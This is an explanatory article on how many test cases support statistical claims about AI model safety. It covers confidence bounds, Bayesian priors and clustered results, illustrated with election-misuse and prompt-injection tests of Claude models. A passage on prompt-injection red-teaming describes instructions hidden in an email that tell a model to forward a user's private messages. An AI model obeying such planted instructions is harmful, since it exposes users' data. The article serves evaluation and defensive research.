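# How many test cases justify a claim that an AI model is safe to release

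## What a release claim says and what a safety test measures

AI developers run safety tests before they release a language model. A typical test consists of a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of prompts and a rule for judging the responses. After release, the same model may answer billions of requests that no tester ever saw. Statistics can partly answer how far the test results apply to those requests, but somebody also has to decide, as a matter of policy, how many failures are acceptable, so no single number of test cases is enough for every release.

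On October 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model. In one test, Anthropic (2026) gave the model 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote or to write material that would intimidate people into not voting. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300, both through the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products, and on the consumer site claude.ai, where standing instructions from Anthropic also apply. Anthropic also gave it 300 legitimate election requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Haiku 5.5 refused one of the legitimate requests (0.33%).

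A reader could take any of these statements away from the 300 safe responses:

- Haiku 5.5 passed these 300 cases (the test result).
- Its failure rate on requests of this kind is below some number (the rate claim).
- It is safe to release (the release claim).

The test result records what happened on 300 requests. A claim about the model's failure rate also covers requests that nobody has tried yet, so it depends on assumptions about how the 300 were chosen. A claim that the model is safe to release also depends on a judgment about how often people will use it and how much harm its failures would do.

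### What the testers counted

A test case is one prompt or scenario that testers give to the model, with a rule for judging the response. A failure is a response that breaks the rule. The grader, either a person or, often, another language model, decides whether a response is a failure.

Whether a response counts as a failure can be a close decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the developer's report of the model's safety tests at release, describes a conversation about elections in which a user repeatedly asked for a roster of supporters with fabricated identities. Mythos 5.1 declined every time, but while declining it described in prose how to construct such a roster. One grader might mark that as a refusal and another as a failure. With automatic graders, the same problem arises in choosing which scores count as failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model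 Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a grading model that scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A cutoff of 0.5 would have given at least as many failures. So "no failures in 300" means that a particular grader, under a particular rule, marked none of the 300 responses as failures.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful prompts to Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. When they took one response per prompt, always using the model's most likely next word, only one prompt (0.3%) produced a harmful response. When they turned on random word choice and took 10,000 responses per prompt, about 56 prompts (17.9%) produced at least one harmful response. Passing a test case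 with one safe response is therefore only weak evidence of what the model would do if a thousand people typed the same prompt.

### From the test result to a failure rate

A claim about a failure rate needs a population, which is the full set of requests the claim covers. The failure rate is the probability that a case drawn from that population ends in a failure. It depends on both the model and the population, so it can change a good deal when the population changes. Anthropic also tested Haiku 5.5 in longer conversations, in which another AI model played a user who tried over several messages to get it to break the election rules. Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations through the API and 98% on claude.ai. Failures rose from none in 300 to one or two in a hundred, although the subject and policy were the same. A sentence such as "the model rarely helps with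 election misuse" therefore has no definite meaning unless the population is specified.

The simplest way to connect the test cases with the population is to draw them independently and at random, so that every request in the population has the same chance of entering the test and the choice of one does not influence the choice of the next. Testers can then calculate an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level. For 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1%. The Haiku 5.5 result could therefore support, at most, a claim that the model fails on fewer than about one in a hundred such requests, but not a claim that it never fails on them.

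Anthropic's descriptions suggest that it did not draw its 300 cases at random. In April 2026 it wrote that the prompts were "based on how people actually talk to Claude about elections", and the Mythos 5.1 system card has similar wording. Writing prompts to match observed patterns is sensible and probably gives more realistic cases than pure invention would. But people who write from patterns tend to write typical requests, and they may leave out the odd phrasings and unusual schemes that a model handles worst. Strictly, the 1% bound applies only to prompts that the same writers would have produced if they had kept writing. Extending it to real users requires a separate justification, which the number of cases does not provide.

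The rate claim also needs some assumptions that are easier to overlook:

- The grader did not let failures through.
- The released model, with its settings and instructions, is the one that the developer tested.
- Nobody trained or tuned the model on these particular prompts.

A 95% confidence level describes the method. If testers repeated the test many times, each time with 300 new random cases, at least 95% of the upper bounds they calculated would be at or above the true failure rate. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that Haiku 5.5 fails less than 1% of the time. That probability also depends on what testers believed before the test. Suppose an outside group had already tried thousands of prompts from the same population and found failures in 5% of them. If Haiku 5.5 then passed all 300 cases, the calculated upper bound would still be 1%, but the result would look like luck or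 a mistake, and nobody would put the chance of a failure rate below 1% at 95%.

### How a test can mislead in either direction

Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% on the same election test through the API, with a margin of 0.66 points either way, which corresponds to one failure in 300. Haiku 5.5 had no failures. Chance alone could easily explain a difference of one response, so the results don't show that Haiku 5.5 is safer on such requests.

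The same element of chance affects a decision to release. In an invented example, a developer sets a tolerable rate of 0.2%, the highest failure rate at which it would still release a model. It runs 300 independent cases and releases the model only if there are no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% should not be released, but it has a 22% chance of passing all 300 cases. That would be a false pass, in which the developer declares a model safe although its failure rate is above the tolerable rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% is good enough to release, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once, which would be a false alarm.

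Lengthening the test to 1,000 cases under the same rule reduces the worse model's chance of a false pass to below 1%, but raises the better model's chance of a false alarm to 63%. To make both errors unlikely, a developer needs more cases and a rule that allows a few failures. Which error matters more depends on who it affects. A false alarm wastes the developer's time and money, while a false pass hurts the people harmed by the model's failures.

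### From a failure rate to a release

Anthropic's own account makes it fairly clear that it did not base its decision to release Haiku 5.5 on the election test. In another test, Anthropic gave the model 61 harmful requests related to hacking, such as requests to write malware, and ran each one ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of them. It also refused 82.6% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. The model therefore failed about one time in six on these tests. Anthropic released it anyway because the tests were run without the extra safeguards in its products, and because the previous version, Haiku 4.5, had done much worse, refusing only 66.6% and 58.9%.

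For the most serious risks, Anthropic based its argument on the model's abilities instead. It concluded that Haiku 5.5 was not capable enough to reach its higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomous research, largely because more capable models had not reached them either. This argument does not depend on how often the model refuses harmful prompts, so testing more of them would not make it much stronger or weaker.

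Where a release does rest on a failure rate, the rate has to be set against exposure, the number of requests that the model will answer. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of failures:

| Failure rate | At a million requests a day | At a billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 failures | 10 million failures |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 failures | 100,000 failures |
| 1 in a million | 1 failure | 1,000 failures |

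Angell and colleagues argue that rare failures matter, using the example of a model that receives a million requests a day and fails on one in a million. They note that people send language models billions of queries every day. However, they treat the average number of failures as the chance of at least one, which works only when the average is far below one. With an average of one failure a day, and failures that occur independently, about 37% of days would have none and some would have two or three. The total over a year would still be about 365. A test with 300 cases would have about a 0.03% chance of finding even one such failure.

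Exposure is likely to be high for a model like Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) describes it as a model for high-volume, cost-sensitive tasks and reports that it costs around 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5.

The 1% bound from the election test applies only to harmful election requests, not to all of this traffic, and such requests are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests that broke the election rules appeared in about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week. At that rate, a million conversations a day would include about 20 with such a request. Even if the model failed on 1% of them, the expected result would be one failure every five days. With a billion conversations a day, it would be 200 failures a day. The expected number of failures therefore depends on how common the relevant requests are, as well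 as on the failure rate.

Exposure can also change after release. In the week that Anthropic analysed, about 0.51% of US conversations on claude.ai were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, although misuse remained rare, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If harmful requests had grown in proportion, the expected number of failures would have risen about tenfold without any change in the model.

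A release claim also has to account for severity, because a failure rate counts every failure equally. On Anthropic's broader test of harmful requests, many of the responses that counted against Mythos 5.1 concerned illegal drugs. In one, the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic describes its grading on this test as deliberately conservative, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. A response that gave someone real help with a biological weapon would also count as one failure. A developer might tolerate a thousand drug responses like these a day but not one such weapons response in a year, so it makes little sense to combine the two in one rate or to set the same tolerable rate for both.

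The number of test cases a release claim needs depends on the tolerable failure rate, the confidence the decision-maker wants, and how the testers chose the cases. If the cases are independent random draws and none fails, about 300 are enough for an upper bound of 1% at 95% confidence, while a bound of one in a million takes about three million. Raising the confidence to 99% increases either number by about half. If the testers draw cases from the wrong population, adding more gives a more precise estimate of a failure rate that has little to do with the release.

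## How many clean results bound a failure rate

After 300 clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, calculated from only the number of cases and the confidence level. The bound holds only if the cases are independent random draws. Cases that share a template or a writer provide less information than the same number of independent cases. With a small change, the calculation also works when a few cases fail.

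### The bound after no failures

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the requests in the population. A randomly drawn case then has a probability of 1 − p of ending safely. Because the cases are independent, the chance that all n end safely is (1 − p)^n. For 300 cases, that chance is 4.9% if the true failure rate is 1% and 0.2% if it is 2%.

The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a chance of exactly 5%:

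(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all n independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any failure rate above this bound, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%, so the method rules those rates out. For n = 300, the bound is 0.994%.

A simple approximation to the bound is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n × p is about 3. For 300 clean cases, the rule gives 1% instead of 0.994%. It slightly overestimates the bound, but the difference is only noticeable in very small tests. For 20 clean cases, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

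The rule became popular in medicine. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) quotes examples from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, including a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatal accident. As *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes, Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

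Drug regulators expect companies to apply the rule to side effects that did not occur in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The article also notes that the rule can suggest a higher frequency for an unobserved side effect than its real one. After a trial with 50 patients, the bound for every side effect that nobody had is about 6%, however harmless the drug. Similarly, a high bound for an AI model may only mean that the test had few cases.

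*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the calculation to eight public sets of harmful prompts. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that handled all of them safely would have an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, or about one failure in 174. The largest set in the paper has 2,100 cases, which would give a bound of 0.14%, or about one in 701.

A clean result also doesn't mean that later tests will be clean. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written text, makes this point about the same formula, which it uses to limit how often a detector wrongly flags human writing. If a detector's true rate of false flags were exactly at the bound, a second test of the same size would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The formula also requires testers to fix the number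 of cases before they see any results.

### How many clean cases a given limit needs

To plan a test, a developer starts from the failure rate that it wants to rule out and solves the same equation for n. The answer is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole case. For 99% confidence, 0.01 takes the place of 0.05:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases at 95% confidence | Clean cases at 99% confidence |
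|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% turns the rule of three into a rule of 4.6, which requires about 50% more clean cases, while lowering the limit on the failure rate tenfold requires ten times as many. For early medical trials, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the general formula over the rule of three because it lets researchers choose the confidence level.

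A test can therefore be large enough to rule out one failure rate but nearly useless for ruling out a lower one. Kaur calculated the chance that a model with a given failure rate would pass a test with no failures. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of passing 520 cases, but one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance. The second model would have a 73% chance of passing the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another public set, and a 12% chance of passing even 2,100 cases. If the highest rate a developer would tolerate were just under 0.1%, all of these passes would be false passes.

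### When some cases fail

A test with one failure still gives an upper bound, but a higher one. The reasoning is the same as before, except that testers look for the failure rate at which a result with this few failures, or fewer, would have a 5% chance. For one failure in n cases, the equation is:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no failures. The second is the chance of exactly one, with a factor of n because any of the n cases could be the one that failed. Each further failure adds another term. The solution has no simple formula, but standard statistical software finds it immediately. The result is called the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the statisticians who published the method in 1934.

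For small failure rates, the bound is again close to a fixed number divided by n. That number is 3.0 after no failures, 4.7 after one, 6.3 after two, 7.8 after three and 10.5 after five. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate election requests, which gives an upper bound of 1.6%, almost five times the observed rate. The older Haiku 4.5 refused none, which gives a bound of 1.0%. Anthropic described the difference between the two models as within the margin of error, and these bounds support that description.

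The bound jumps with each failure and falls slowly between failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an experiment that sampled many responses to a single prompt and recalculated the interval along the way. The upper limit fell steadily when the model chose words with less randomness and produced no harmful responses. With more randomness, it produced four, and the limits jumped. If only the last of 300 cases fails, the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 1.6%. Bringing it back below 1% takes 473 cases in total, with no further failures.

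Nazeri and colleagues calculate two-sided 95% intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each of the lower and upper limits. A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% at the upper limit. With no failures in n cases, the two-sided upper limit is about 3.7/n, or 1.22% for 300 cases, and ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 368 clean cases instead of 299. With one failure in 300 cases, the two-sided interval runs from 0.008% to 1.84%.

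A developer who only wants to show that failures are rare enough can use the one-sided bound, because a model that fails less often than expected is no reason to delay a release. The lower limit of a two-sided interval is useful for showing that the model does fail. Two developers can report different "95%" upper limits for identical results if one uses a one-sided bound and the other a two-sided interval, so a reader who compares them needs to know which one each developer used.

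### Why the usual plus-or-minus interval breaks

Many evaluations report a percentage with a margin on either side. The usual 95% formula is:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

The usual confidence interval for a failure rate relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. The approximation is good when a test contains plenty of both failures and safe responses, but safety tests often contain hardly any failures.

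When a test finds no failures, the normal-approximation formula gives a failure rate of 0% ± 0%, whether the test had 300 cases or three. With one failure in 300, it gives 0.33% ± 0.65 points, an interval from −0.32% to 0.98%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and when developers report the rate of safe responses instead, the same error puts the upper end above 100%, as in the 99.67% ± 0.66 points for Claude Mythos 5.1. A less visible but more serious error is that the upper end of the failure-rate interval is too low. At 0.98%, it is about half the Clopper-Pearson limit of 1.84% and slightly below the one-sided bound for a test with no failures.

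In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals contain the true rate, which is known as coverage. They used simulated tests because the true rate of a real model is unknown. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 sets of results for each rate at test sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 cases, for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. With 100 cases, the plus-or-minus intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the percentage was lower for smaller tests.

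Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. To make one, an analyst repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and measures how much the observed failure rate varies across them. If the original results contain no failures, the new samples don't either, so this interval has zero width too.

The 2.5-point shortfall understates the problem for safety tests, because the simulation spreads the true rates evenly over the whole range, while safety tests deal with rates close to zero, where the approximation is at its worst. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage for a true failure rate of 0.5%. It rises slowly with the number of cases to 94.5% at 591 cases, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

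The drop occurs because one more test case moves the upper end of the interval for a single failure from just above the true rate (0.5006% with 591 cases) to just below it (0.4997% with 592). A model with this failure rate has about a 15% chance of failing exactly once in 592 cases, and that result now gives an interval that misses the true rate. It has another 5% chance of not failing at all, which gives the zero-width interval. Nearly all the misses are therefore in the dangerous direction, with the whole interval below the true failure rate.

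Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, though they deliberately avoid a fixed cutoff. When failures are rare, a few hundred cases is too few. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found another drop in coverage, to 89.8%, at 1,876 cases. The expected number of failures matters more than the number of cases, but it isn't a reliable guide either. Some textbooks allow the formula when the expected number is at least five, but Brown and colleagues showed that coverage can still fall to 87.5% or lower.

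Both groups recommend the Wilson interval as a replacement. For each candidate failure rate, it uses the random variation expected at that rate rather than at the observed rate, so it keeps a sensible width when there are no failures. Bowyer and colleagues found that the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval performed well even in small tests, and they note that the Clopper-Pearson interval tends to be wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on coverage of at least 95% at every possible true rate. Thulin (2013) makes a similar point in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explaining that the shorter intervals have the right coverage on average but may have less at particular rates.

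Insisting on guaranteed coverage seems reasonable for a release decision. A developer has one model with one failure rate, and coverage that is right on average over all possible rates can be poor at that one. The extra width is also modest when failures are few. After 300 clean cases, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.89%, compared with 0.99% for Clopper-Pearson. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.9% has a 6.6% chance of passing all 300 cases, so the Wilson bound would be too low more often than the stated 5%.

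### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian methods can give the probability that a model's failure rate is below 1%, which a confidence level does not. They require a prior, a description of what someone believed about the failure rate before the test.

The usual prior, or starting distribution, for a failure rate is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it carries roughly the same information as an earlier test with a failures in a + b cases. After a test with k failures in n cases, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), called the posterior. Someone who starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then sees 300 clean cases ends up with Beta(1, 301). This gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.99%, almost the same as the 1% bound from the rule of three.

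Other priors give quite different answers after the same 300 clean cases:

| Prior | What it assumes | Average failure rate after the test | Rate with 95% probability below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Every rate is equally likely | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Rates near 0% and 100% are more likely | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| Beta(1, 999) | As if 1 of 1,000 earlier cases had failed | 0.08% | 0.23% |
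| Beta(5, 95) | As if 5 of 100 earlier cases had failed | 1.25% | 2.3% |

The highest of these upper limits is about ten times the lowest, although the test results are identical. Even Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5), which statisticians commonly use when they want the prior to have little influence, give limits that differ by about a third. The limits depend heavily on the prior because the test had no failures. The choice between these two priors would hardly matter in a test with plenty of failures.

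Winkler and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. An older drug caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new drug had that reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old drug's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior with the old drug's risk as its mean and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. With that prior, the upper bound after the 167 patients was 0.11%.

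They argue that analysts should use everything they know and that priors meant to be neutral are often absurd. Before any test, Beta(1, 1) gives a 50% chance that the new drug harms more than half of all patients. Bowyer and colleagues prefer that prior anyway, because they want the benchmark results to determine the interval. They warn that an informative prior can be arbitrary or unjustified. Both arguments have force, but in a release decision the developer would usually choose the prior and also benefit from an optimistic one. A previous model's good record is evidence about the new model only if the two are similar in the relevant way, which is often what the test is meant to find out. A decision that holds under both Beta(5, 95) and Beta(1, 999) deserves more trust than one that depends on which prior is used.

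Winkler and colleagues also show that an upper bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the doctors had used the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. With the average rate after Bayesian updating, it was 5.3%. The cautious estimate of the test's error rate led to a less cautious estimate of the baby's risk, because it made a false positive seem more likely. The same could happen if a developer used an upper bound on its old model's failure rate as the standard for a new model. The less the developer had tested the old model, the easier the standard would be to meet.

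Kaur uses a simpler Bayesian calculation with only two candidate failure rates, one twice the other. If someone considers 1% and 0.5% equally likely, 520 clean cases reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces it only to 44%. With those lower rates, one failure in 520 cases raises the probability of the higher rate to 61%. With 1% and 0.5%, one failure still lowers that probability to 13%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have produced about five failures.

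A full posterior can also answer questions about individual prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own Beta distribution and estimates the pass rate of the worst one. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, it concludes that the tested system almost never passed at least one prompt, which an average over all prompts could easily hide. For 100 prompts, the calculation takes less than a second and needs no further responses from the model.

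### The chance that a safe model passes

The sample sizes in the table limit the chance of passing an unsafe model, but not the chance of rejecting a safe one. Suppose a developer tolerates a failure rate of 0.1% and will release a model only if it completes 2,995 test cases without a failure. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail 1.5 cases on average and have a 78% chance of failing at least one. Even at a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, a model would be rejected 26% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.0035%, roughly one twenty-eighth of the limit.

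A larger test that permits a few failures is much fairer to good models. Each rule below gives a model at the limit of 0.1% a chance of about 5% of passing:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | 99.9% |
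| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The most useful rule depends on how far below the limit the developer expects the true failure rate to be. If the true rate is probably around a tenth of the limit, allowing one failure instead of none cuts the chance of a false alarm from 26% to 8% and takes 58% more cases, which seems worthwhile. If the true rate is probably around half the limit, the developer needs about six and a half times as many cases as the zero-failure rule requires to have more than an 80% chance of passing, and it might do better to improve the model first. The developer has to choose the rule before the test, because raising the allowance from one failure to two after the second has occurred would push the chance of a false pass above 5%.

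*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems in their intended operating conditions, accounts for both kinds of error with a standard power analysis. It also calculates the number of test cases from how precisely testers want to estimate the failure rate. The approximate margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of cases, so a margin of d requires about 3.84 × p/d² cases. Estimating a rate of around 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 15,400 cases. The developer has to guess the failure rate before using this formula, and a guess of zero gives a requirement of zero test cases.

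The number of cases needed to avoid false alarms grows in inverse proportion to the tolerable failure rate. If that rate is one in a million, a test that allows no failures needs about 3 million cases, and a model with half that failure rate would still fail the test 78% of the time. Allowing 12 failures would again give that model an 82% chance of passing, but the test would need more than 19 million cases.

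## What counts as one test case

The rule of three applies only when test cases are independent. A developer can easily get thousands of results by rerunning the same prompts, but a model that has refused a request once will probably refuse it again, so each repeat adds less information than a new request would. Translations and paraphrases of one prompt also add less, as do conversations that testers build from one scenario. Statisticians call each group of related results a cluster.

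Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 against prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as an email telling it to forward the user's private messages. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, trained against earlier Claude models, made 200 attempts in each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the 10,800 attempts succeeded. Against the older Haiku 4.5, 58% succeeded in coding tasks and 19% in computer use, so the new model is clearly much harder to attack in these scenarios. Its failure rate in other scenarios is less certain, because all 10,800 attempts were repeats of the same 54 test cases.

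### How much information related results carry

The square root in the usual plus-or-minus formula is the standard error, which measures how far an observed rate typically falls from the true one by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The formula starts with the usual standard error (SE) and adds a term for related results:

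clustered SE = √(SE² + S/n²)

To find S, an analyst multiplies the deviations from the overall average for every pair of results in the same cluster, then adds up the products, counting each pair in both orders. If related results tend to fall on the same side of the average, S is positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. If all results within a cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. The clusters still have to be independent of one another.

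Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three public tests. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the usual one. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test that has only three or four questions per passage. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases, DROP gave only about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions would have.

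For planning, a simpler formula is often enough. The design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965, is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of a result:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of results per cluster, and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster, which is the share of all variation that lies between clusters. The correlation is 0 when results from the same cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 when they are identical. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would provide as much information. A design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22% wider. When clusters differ in size, using the average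 size for m is usually accurate enough.

The correlation varies widely between tests. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions built from each rule. Its average correlation was about 0.9, so its precision depended almost entirely on the number of rules. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, and the three best models could no longer be distinguished.

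| What the cluster shares | Number of results | r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage of text (RACE-H) | 3,498 | about 0.1 | about 2,900 |
| A prompt, answered 20 times | 2,400 | 0.26 | 407 |
| A problem in ten languages (MGSM) | 2,500 | about 0.3 | about 700 |
| A passage of text (DROP) | 9,622 | about 0.5 | about 1,000 |
| A maintenance rule | several thousand | about 0.9 | about 130 |

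The figures for the three tests that Miller analysed follow from the ratios above and the average cluster sizes. None of the five tests is a safety test, so the figures only indicate what range is plausible. They do suggest that testers can't guess r from the type of cluster, since r differs by a factor of about five between two reading tests with the same structure.

Miller also explains why repeated runs soon add little. A test's average score varies partly because prompts differ in difficulty and partly because the model's answers to the same prompt differ between runs. Running each prompt K times divides the variance from the second source by K but leaves the variance from the first unchanged. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts. Running every prompt twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it six times cuts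 it by five-ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Adding new prompts reduces the variance from both sources.

Repeated runs can also make it unclear what a reported failure count means. Kaur discusses a test of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Four prompts out of 328 is 1.2%, with a two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the test produced 1,640 of them. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Anthropic noted that about half the responses to one of the prompts were affected, which is consistent with a high correlation between responses to the same prompt, but the published figures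 aren't enough to calculate the rate per response.

If a simulated user follows each of ten scripts in ten conversations, the 100 conversations form ten clusters. Messages within a conversation are even less independent because each depends on the reply before it, so a 20-message conversation counts as one result.

### What 54 scenarios can bound

In the Haiku 5.5 test, m is 200. If r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 10,800 attempts give about as much information as 517 independent ones. Even a correlation this small has a large effect when clusters are this big. Running every scenario 2,000 times instead of 200 would raise the effective sample size only to about 538, because it can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by r, which is 540 here.

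Anthropic's figure of fewer than one in 1,000 allows for up to ten successful attacks. Suppose, to keep the calculation simple, that there were none. The upper bound on the failure rate then depends heavily on r:

| r | Effective number of attempts | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,800 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 3,612 | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 517 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 107 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 54 | 5.4% |

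These bounds come from putting the effective sample size into the formula for clean results. Kaur warns against this shortcut in published results because the effective sample size isn't a real count of trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution whose spread matches r. For r = 0.1 and no successful attacks, the model gives an upper bound of about 0.19%, a third of the figure in the table.

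The lower figure isn't necessarily the better one. Suppose most scenarios are completely safe and attacks on the few vulnerable ones succeed about one time in ten. The correlation is again 0.1, but the upper bound is 0.57%, close to the shortcut's result. The two calculations differ only in their assumption about how the chance of failure varies between scenarios, and a test with no failures provides almost no evidence about that.

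Testers also can't estimate the correlation r from a test in which every attempt has the same result. r is the variation between scenarios divided by the total variation, and here both are zero, so the ratio is undefined. Miller's clustered standard error is also zero in this case, like the usual standard error.

Testers could use the value of r from Haiku 4.5, against which many attacks succeeded, but the correlation can change as failures become rarer. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined this with 946 documents in which every sentence had a score. Drawing whole documents instead of separate sentences reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 for a cutoff that 20% of sentences exceeded, and by a factor of 1.6 for a cutoff that only 5% exceeded. Applying the correlation from the 20% cutoff to the 5% cutoff would therefore have been too cautious. For attacks on a model,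 the correlation might instead rise as failures become rarer, for instance if a developer had fixed all the ordinary weaknesses and left one unusual scenario in which the attack nearly always works.

Counting scenarios instead of attempts avoids the need for r. If none of the 54 scenarios had a successful attack, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/54), or about 5.4%. This bounds the share of new scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts would succeed. The failure rate per attempt can't be higher than that share, so 5.4% is also an upper bound on that rate, whatever the correlation. The scenarios still have to be random draws from the population in the claim.

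The 5.4% bound is about 200 times the 0.03% bound that comes from treating all 10,800 attempts as independent. The true failure rate is probably much closer to the lower figure, because only a strange pattern of vulnerabilities would produce a rate near 5% and no successful attempts in 54 scenarios. But a developer whose release claim depends on the lower figure is making an assumption about r and should state it.

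Spreading the same number of attempts over more scenarios would have given a much stronger result. If Gray Swan's attacker had made 20 attempts in each of 540 scenarios, the effective sample size at r = 0.1 would have been about 3,700, and the bound that doesn't depend on r would have been 0.55%. But somebody would have to write 486 more scenarios, which takes a lot of time, and if they only varied the existing 54, the results would again be correlated.

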